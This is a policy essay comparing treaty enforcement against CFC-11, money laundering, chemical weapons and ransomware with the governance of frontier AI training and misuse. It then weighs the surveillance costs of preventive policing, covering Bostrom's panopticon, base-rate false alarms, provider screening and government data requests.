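Secret AI training would be harder to detect than illegal foam. Anyone who makes foam with CFC-11 releases some of it into air that other countries can sample, whereas a training run emits nothing that shows what the chips are computing. Satellites can spot a large data centre's cooling equipment and power supply, but a data centre serving customers could look the same. Five years passed between the first extra CFC-11 emissions and their publication, a delay that would be far too long for AI. China also gave up little by enforcing the ban, since legal substitutes existed and the offenders were small workshops, but a government would lose much more by stopping its leading AI lab.

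### Dirty money

The Financial Action Task Force, founded by the G7 countries in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Under these standards, governments should, for example, make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and should be able to find out who really owns a company. The standards are not a treaty, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them. Officials from other countries periodically review each country's laws and how well they work. A country with serious weaknesses goes on a public "grey list" and must follow an agreed plan to get off it. The worst cases go on a blacklist, and the task force can ask its members to restrict dealings with them.

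*Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank study, notes that grey-listing imposes no formal restrictions on payments. The pressure comes from foreign banks, which may ask customers in a listed country for more paperwork, charge them more or drop them. Banks do this because their own regulators may punish them for handling dirty money. In 2012, HSBC paid American authorities $1.9 billion over its failures to prevent money laundering.

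In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that gray-listing reduced capital inflows to emerging and developing countries by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. For an economy of 300 billion dollars, that is about 23 billion, more than four times what the hypothetical host state in the earlier example gained from lax AI rules. The estimate could be too high if listed countries have other problems that deter investors, or too low if banks pull back during the review, before the listing that the study measures.

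In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), the political scientist Julia Morse argues that this market pressure changes laws. She finds that listed governments criminalized terrorist financing to the task force's standard sooner than unlisted ones did. Ministers who had ignored years of diplomatic requests began to act when their own banks complained about losing business abroad.

Pakistan's case shows that the pressure can affect how a state enforces its laws as well as which laws it passes. The task force put Pakistan on the grey list in June 2018. In February 2020, days before the task force met to review the country's progress, a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed of terrorist financing. Saeed founded the militant group that India and the United States blame for the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. He had lived openly in Pakistan for years, and the authorities had repeatedly detained and released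 him. Pakistan came off the list in October 2022. The timing suggests that financial pressure persuaded the government to act against a man it had long tolerated, though Pakistan was also under American and Indian pressure.

Laws have improved more than results. In its own 2022 review, the task force found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law or regulation, up from 36 per cent in 2012. About half had adequate rules for finding out who owns companies, but only 9 per cent were applying them effectively. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized about 0.2 per cent of the money that criminals laundered through the financial system. Even if the share had risen tenfold since then, criminals would keep about 98 per cent. Nobody can measure laundering accurately, though, and seizures may understate the benefit, since some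 criminals presumably give up or pay more to hide their money.

A government can pass a law in a few weeks to satisfy reviewers, but training investigators to enforce it takes years, and they may end up investigating the government's friends. Certifying states for AI, as Trager and colleagues propose, would probably have the same weakness, since states could pass the required laws without enforcing them.

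The method also works poorly on financial powers. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying company owners, but it never went on the grey list. Few banks could have stopped dealing with American customers anyway. For AI, chip suppliers and cloud providers could play the banks' part, and many of the largest are American. They could cut off a small host state if their own regulators fined them for supplying it. Like Trager and colleagues' trade penalties, though, this pressure would be weak against the United States and China.

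### Inspectors in private factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than the money-laundering standards because it lets international inspectors into private plants. Each of its 193 members must make it a crime for anyone on its territory to do what the treaty forbids states to do, such as make or stockpile chemical weapons. Companies that handle certain chemicals must declare them to their government, which passes the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

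In 2019, before the Covid pandemic disrupted its work, the OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections. About 5,000 plants were liable to inspection. If inspectors had chosen among them at random, a plant that diverted chemicals for five years would have had about a 22 per cent chance of at least one visit in that time. In practice, inspectors visit plants with more dangerous chemicals more often. The same number of inspections would allow a monthly visit to each of twenty frontier data centres.

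Chemical companies accepted these inspections partly because they had helped to design them. The American trade association behind Responsible Care advised the negotiators, and companies hosted trial inspections. Plant managers may protect secrets through "managed access", covering equipment or restricting where inspectors go, as long as they offer another way to show that nothing illegal is happening. Lower-risk plants get five days' notice, and their inspections last no more than a day.

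Trade was another reason for the companies to support the treaty. Members may not trade certain chemicals with non-members, and the American association warned that staying out could cost its companies about $600 million a year in exports. The industry also wanted to distance itself from poison gas.

Biological weapons show what happens without such a bargain. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly because it might expose companies' secrets. The Soviet Union, while a member of the convention, ran a secret biological weapons programme, which defectors revealed.

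By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Those weapons belonged to governments, and the evidence on private actors is thinner. Two decades after the treaty took effect, roughly a third of members still lacked laws covering all its basic duties. Diversion of chemicals from declared plants appears to be rare. Inspections may have helped, but few honest chemical companies would have wanted to make nerve agents anyway.

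Routine inspections are also badly suited to finding a secret workshop. Aum Shinrikyo made its sarin in its own building in Japan, two years before the treaty took effect. Japan had no specific law against making sarin until the month after Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway. The treaty would have required such a law, which would have given the police grounds to act sooner, but Aum would almost certainly not have declared its plant for inspection.

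Any member that suspects a secret site can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop one. This rule is much stronger than the one in Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty, whose council needs consensus to order an inspection. Yet no government asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser risked revealing its intelligence sources, or being embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. American law also allows the president to refuse a challenge inspection that could threaten national security, and other governments could cite that law as an excuse to refuse inspections themselves.

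Managed access could ease frontier labs' biggest worry, that inspectors will learn how the best models work. A lab might let inspectors check its chip logs and test results but keep its training methods hidden. Five days' notice would be far too long, though. Chemicals leave residues in pipes and tanks, whereas an operator could delete the records of a training run in minutes unless tamper-proof hardware kept a copy. Inspections also do little harm to most chemical companies' business because they never planned to make weapons, but an inspector at an AI lab might stop the training of a product the lab expected to earn billions.

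### Ransomware gangs and their hosts

The voluntary UN norm on due diligence in cyberspace, adopted in 2015 and reaffirmed by all members in 2021, asks states not to knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful acts against others. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Victims notice an attack at once, and investigators can often trace the ransom through public records of cryptocurrency payments. American prosecutors have named many suspects, and a good number of them live in Russia.

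REvil, one of the most damaging ransomware gangs, rented its software to other criminals for a share of the proceeds. In 2021 its attacks forced the meat company JBS to pay 11 million dollars and, through the software firm Kaseya, hit up to 1,500 businesses in one weekend. The software shut itself down on computers set to Russian or any of several other languages of the former Soviet Union. Russia therefore suffered little from the gang, and its government had little reason of its own to stop the attacks.

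President Joe Biden pressed President Vladimir Putin about ransomware that summer, and the two governments opened a channel for sharing information about suspects. On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that at the Americans' request it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 people and seized more than 426 million roubles, along with dollars, euros, cryptocurrency and 20 luxury cars. So the Russian state could find the gang when it chose to. Russian troops were gathering on Ukraine's border at the time, and some Western analysts saw the arrests as a bargaining move.

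Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later. In April a Russian official said that Washington had closed the channel. Russia continued to prosecute the REvil defendants, but for trading in stolen payment-card data and, in some cases, handling malicious software, rather than for extorting foreign companies. In October 2024 a court sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years. In June 2025 another four received five years and were released because they had already served the time. Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian who had carried out the Kaseya attack, received a longer sentence. Polish police arrested him at the border in 2021, and an American court later gave him 13 years and seven months.

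Russia's unwillingness to prosecute the suspects for extortion seems to have mattered more than any lack of evidence. Russian officials could reply that prosecutors had no case once the Americans stopped sending evidence. That may be part of the explanation, but the FSB had the suspects, their computers and their money. In a prisoner exchange in August 2024, Moscow even got two Russian hackers back from American prisons.

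Western governments also had little pressure left to apply, because they had already imposed heavy sanctions on Russia for invading Ukraine. Threatening more over ransomware could hardly have changed Moscow's calculation. When states link issues to support cooperation, a breakdown over one can also end cooperation on the others. A crisis over Taiwan might damage an AI agreement between the United States and China in the same way.

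Police have had more success when they acted without the host state's help. In February 2024 British, American and other agencies took over the servers of LockBit, then the most active ransomware gang, and later identified its alleged leader, a Russian who remains out of their reach. The research firm Chainalysis estimates that ransom payments fell from a record $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024, partly because more victims refused to pay. However, the gangs often regroup under new names.

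New UN agreements don't remove the safe havens. A convention against cybercrime, which Russia first proposed, opened for signature in October 2025 and takes effect once forty states have ratified it. It lets a country refuse to extradite its own citizens, as Russia's constitution requires, if the country refers the case to its own prosecutors. UN members also agreed in 2025 to create a permanent forum on cyber norms, starting in 2026. A government that wants to protect a gang can take part in both and still drop the investigation.

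### What AI training and AI misuse resemble

The table compares the four cases with AI. The entries are rough judgements, and a few well-known cases cannot show which factor matters most.

| Case | Can outsiders detect it? | Private actors | Market pressure on the host | Host state's interest in stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Yes, from the air, but slowly | Many small foam makers, few producers | Weak, apart from the treaty's fund | Moderate, as enforcement was cheap |
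| Dirty money | Laws yes, laundering rarely | Thousands of banks, countless criminals | Strong, except on financial powers | Mixed, as some officials profit |
| Chemical weapons | Declared plants yes, secret ones rarely | About 5,000 plants, very few would-be poisoners | Moderate, through trade limits | Strong in most states |
| Ransomware | Yes, as soon as it strikes | Dozens of gangs and their many partners | Weak on a state already under sanctions | Weak if victims are abroad |
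| Frontier AI training | Large sites yes, their work only with inspection | A dozen or two labs | Strong on small hosts, weak on the United States and China | Weak to moderate, as the state wants the product |
| AI misuse | Often only after harm | Thousands or more | Weak on the users themselves | Depends on who would suffer |

Frontier training looks most like the chemical industry. A few known companies work at large fixed sites, they have secrets that managed access could protect, and they care about trade. But most governments had already given up chemical weapons when they accepted inspections, whereas the United States and China both want stronger AI. If those two governments agreed to limit training, chemical-style inspections could verify the limit. The money-laundering case suggests that market pressure could then get smaller host states to adopt it, at least on paper.

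Using AI for cyberattacks looks most like ransomware. There are many attackers, they can work from a flat, and a host government may tolerate them as long as they attack foreigners. Better AI would let a gang do more with fewer people, so foreign police would have fewer suspects to catch travelling abroad.

Biological misuse is different because a contagious pathogen does not stop at the border. Even a government that shelters hackers has a strong reason to arrest anyone making such a pathogen. Its problem would be finding small workshops that look much like legal ones, which is closer to the problem China had with its foam makers.

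For a host state to stop a private actor in time, somebody must notice the activity and trace it to a country, the government there must be willing to act, and its police must find the right people. If each of these four steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, all four succeed only about 41 per cent of the time. Efforts against ransomware usually fail because the government is unwilling to act. A frontier lab is fairly easy to notice and trace, so the main doubt is again whether the government would be willing to act. Nearly every government would be willing to act against someone making a pathogen at home, but the first sign of the activity might be the first patients.

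## Whether policing individuals recreates the power it was meant to avoid

To stop someone from making a pathogen before anyone falls ill, police have to notice the preparations without knowing in advance whom to watch. Many opponents of a global sovereign rely on strong domestic policing to do this. Critics object that this gives many states the kind of power those opponents didn't want a global sovereign to have.

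The argument starts from the premise that a small group can cause a catastrophe. Punishment comes too late and does not deter people who are willing to die, so the police must act during the preparations. Anyone capable of an attack might be preparing one, so the police must watch everyone who is capable. Bostrom argues that a state that declines to do this endangers the others, and that they will press it to comply. Plots cross borders, so governments will also share what they learn. Eventually every capable person on earth is watched by at least one government, and each government can ask the others for whatever it doesn't know. Together, governments then hold much of a sovereign's power over individuals, but nobody has the power to keep the peace between states.

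Dividing the power among many states changes the risk. Suppose any government that watches everyone has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of becoming a tyranny. With two hundred independent states of equal size, the chance that at least one becomes a tyranny is 18 per cent a year, while for a single world state it is 0.1 per cent. The average share of humanity that falls under tyranny each year is the same either way. But when one state among many becomes a tyranny, people elsewhere can take in refugees and show that other ways of governing work. This advantage shrinks if states copy one another's systems or pool their data, because they will then tend to become tyrannies together.

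### Bostrom's high-tech panopticon

Bostrom's most intensive version of preventive policing is named after the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways a government might use such a system.

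He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumption, and it would pay for little monitoring by people. If an officer cost $30,000 a year and the whole budget went on officers, each one on duty would have to watch about 900 people, so software would do nearly all the monitoring.

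Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. Even if it were built in advance and left switched off, it would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". Safeguards could include requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system could operate and showing each official only the information needed for a decision, but he leaves open how likely this is to work. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis, though he concedes that even a well-run system might inspire copies without democratic safeguards.

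When the paper was still a draft, a reader in the forum discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* warned that people would report this extreme hypothetical as a recommendation. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it a "one-size-fits-all antidote". A reader replied that Bostrom would agree that totalitarianism carries enormous risks. The essayist admitted that some of the wording was sloppy, since Bostrom gives only one reason among others for surveillance.

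A more damaging criticism is that emergency powers tend to grow. Helbing (2013) argued in *Qualified Trust, not Surveillance, is the Basis of a Stable Society* that since September 2001 each terrorist threat had given most democracies new reasons to extend their security powers. Bostrom himself thinks societies could drift into near-total surveillance because each step is convenient.

### A million false alarms

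Suppose an AI provider has a billion users, 100 of whom plan mass harm. Its test catches 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 99 plotters and about a million innocent people, so a flagged user has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a plotter. The base-rate problem is that even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when its target is very rare.

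The provider could check the flagged users again, or test only a narrower pool, such as a million users who ask detailed questions about dangerous pathogens. Under the table's assumptions, this pool contains 80 of the 100 plotters.

| Method | Plotters found | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test on all users | 99 | 1,000,000 | About 10,000 |
| A second, independent test of equal accuracy | 98 | 1,000 | About 10 |
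| A second test that clears only 90% of the innocent | 98 | 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| One test on the narrower pool | 79 | 1,000 | About 13 |
| Two independent tests on the narrower pool | 78 | 1 | About 0.01 |

Bostrom expects that if easy nuclear weapons had destroyed a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Testing all users once would flag about 10,000 innocent people for every real plotter, a hundred times that ratio. A second test greatly improves the result, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A reviewer who reads the same messages may wrongly suspect the same novelist or toxicologist. Testing a narrower pool of users misses the 20 plotters outside it, and others will stay out of the pool if they learn what puts people in it. If a single release of a pathogen can kill billions, even two missed plotters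 may be too many.

Security experts raised this problem in the 2000s, when they wrote about data mining for terrorists. Schneier (2006), in *Data Mining for Terrorists*, calculated that hypothetical software searching a trillion phone calls, purchases and other events for ten real plots would raise a billion false alarms for each plot. The US National Research Council, quoted in The Noisy Channel's *NRC report data mining won't find the terrorists* (2008), said that identifying terrorists automatically was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal".

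The European Union already screens air passengers' booking records for signs of terrorism and serious crime. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy would wrongly flag about 500,000 passengers a year. The law requires a person to recheck every hit, but the real error rate is secret. Wernick and colleagues also surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland and found that they would accept wrongly flagging 14.7 per cent of air passengers, or more than 70 million people a year. Finns have unusually high trust in their authorities, and the respondents may have found it hard to weigh harm to strangers. Public consent may therefore be a weak limit on such systems.

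AI companies have reduced false alarms by adding stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a test that needs little computing power screens every exchange with the model and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate test. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges in real traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier system. At the lower rate, if flags fell at random, someone who had 1,000 exchanges would have a 39 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. A flag only blocks an answer, which does an innocent person much less harm than a visit from the police.

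Companies can have people review flagged cases before calling the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff assess what the software flags and that serious cases get a deeper investigation. The company notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not disclose how many users it had screened or how many referrals led to arrests. If it screened a billion users, it referred about one in five million. Review can apparently keep referrals rare, but outsiders cannot tell how many were justified or how many plotters the reviewers dismissed.

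Companies may come under pressure to refer more people. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, reports 30 new suits over OpenAI's alleged role in a school massacre in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. If courts make companies pay for violence that users discussed beforehand, reporting doubtful cases will look like the safer choice.

### From chip factories to private devices

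Governments can apply control at six points, which the table ranks from least to most intrusive. The ranking is a judgement based on how many people each control affects and how private the things inspected would be.

| Point of control | Who comes under scrutiny | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | A few manufacturers and their buyers | Large diversions of new chips | Chips already sold |
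| Data centres | Operators of large sites | Big unlicensed training runs | Small or scattered runs |
| Developers | A few dozen organisations and their staff | Dangerous models before release, poor security | Secret developers, altered copies |
| Cloud customers | Thousands of large renters, or millions if checks cover everyone | Known front companies, unusually heavy use | People with their own hardware |
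| Individual users | More than a billion people | Plotters who reveal their plans to a hosted model | Open models that people run themselves |
| Private devices | Billions of people | Dangerous models in private use | Devices that owners hide or alter |

Intrusion increases most when policing extends from cloud customers to individual users, because inspectors then read what people write in private. Before that point, they mostly deal with businesses and look at shipments, electricity, test results and payments. A company that checks only who rents a thousand chips has no reason to read a student's conversations.

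### Control high in the supply chain

Supporters of compute controls reply that the first three rows affect so few people that they hardly resemble a Leviathan. This reply is good on privacy but less convincing on power, because a government that licenses a dozen labs can influence what a billion people can ask an AI.

An authoritarian host state could use even the least intrusive controls oppressively. Much of China's security assessments already concerns political content. Its citizens might escape censorship by running a foreign open-weight model, but someone plotting an attack could escape safety controls the same way. If a government blocks access to such models to protect the public from pathogens, dissidents lose access too.

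AI companies can refuse to help governments misuse their models. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement discredit Japan's prime minister. OpenAI inferred from the user's requests that Chinese police were making a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) recommends that providers set enforceable limits on state customers, for example by banning mass domestic surveillance in contracts and keeping the model on the provider's own servers. Such limits would not bind a police force that downloaded an open model, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a democratic government may also push a company to drop them.

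### Courts, warrants and rival states

Another reply is that many Leviathans would have limits that a world state would lack. Judges can require warrants, voters can remove governments, and foreign states can shelter critics.

American phone records are a useful test of whether limits on surveillance work. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' calls. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. A government oversight board then found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had not authorised it, and Congress ended the bulk collection. The limits worked, but only after more than a decade and a leak. Snowden also needed a rival state, Russia, to give him refuge,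 and there would be no rival state under a world government.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the political scientist Steven Feldstein's finding that even democracies with strong oversight "frequently fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programs". Governments are also asking AI companies for more data. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* counts 309 requests in the second half of 2025, and the company disclosed data in response to 209 of them. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 requests for the first half of 2026, about two and a half times as many. The requests are few for a service of OpenAI's size, and the refusals suggest that governments don't always get the data they request.

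Legal process limits what a government can demand, but a company can also volunteer information. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies in Florida arrested a woman after Anthropic told police about a chat in which she allegedly threatened to shoot up a sheriff's office. Rijo describes a Brazilian case in which OpenAI passed information about a farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities accused him of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers, and held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's report may have saved a child's life, but it also shows how an American company's monitoring can lead to detention abroad. The many-Leviathans objection predicts this kind of information sharing.

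Authoritarian states lack most of these domestic limits. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the money and labour needed for mass surveillance, and that predictive policing lets a regime act against opponents early. In *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2006), Schneier observed that surveillance too inaccurate to find terrorists could still be useful for monitoring political opposition. Critics of a government are far more common than terrorists, so the base-rate problem is smaller, and a regime may not mind harassing the wrong people.

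People can still take refuge from such a regime in rival states, but it can follow them there. *Dark Path* (2026), a study of Chinese influence in El Salvador, describes how China exports surveillance equipment and police training, and how its security ministry ran illegal police stations in cities such as New York to monitor dissidents. Unless the other members could demand evidence and refuse requests, an agreement to share data on suspected AI terrorists would give such a government another way to find its critics, and much of the protection that comes from having many states would disappear.

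### When the capability fits on a private device

Suppose a model able to guide a beginner through making a pathogen runs on a gaming computer with no internet connection. Chip controls come too late for hardware already sold, and no provider sees the conversation. To control use of the model itself, police would have to inspect private devices. An automatic scan could look for known weights, but an owner could alter the weights or keep an old computer offline. Preventing such evasion would take something close to Bostrom's freedom tag, whose cameras would record whatever people typed.

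Warrants offer little help because a computer that gives no outward sign of what it is doing gives police no grounds for suspicion. A judge should not authorise a search based on a single flag when 9,999 in 10,000 such flags are wrong. Two independent tests on the narrower pool would easily justify a search, since 78 of the 79 people they flagged would be plotters. Courts can therefore support targeted policing, but they could not allow searches of everyone's devices without giving up the protection that warrants provide.

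An authoritarian government would not need the warrant. It could use the same scans to find banned books and dissidents' messages, and exempt its own officials from them. Other governments might tolerate this or even supply the software, because they too would fear a pathogen made in that country.

Police could instead monitor the things a plotter needs besides a computer. Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking important biological materials and equipment, making suppliers check their customers, and vetting people who work in certain laboratories. He also mentions giving tags only to people on a watch list, or just keeping people under weak suspicion away from dangerous equipment. All of these measures reduce the number of people being watched, and most don't affect ordinary computer users. They would not stop a cyberattack, which needs only a computer and a connection.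 For cyberattacks, the alternative to searching devices is defence good enough to survive the attacks that get through.

The many-Leviathans objection is strongest if a capability that could destroy civilisation fits on a private device and can be used without scarce resources. A global sovereign would face the same dilemma.
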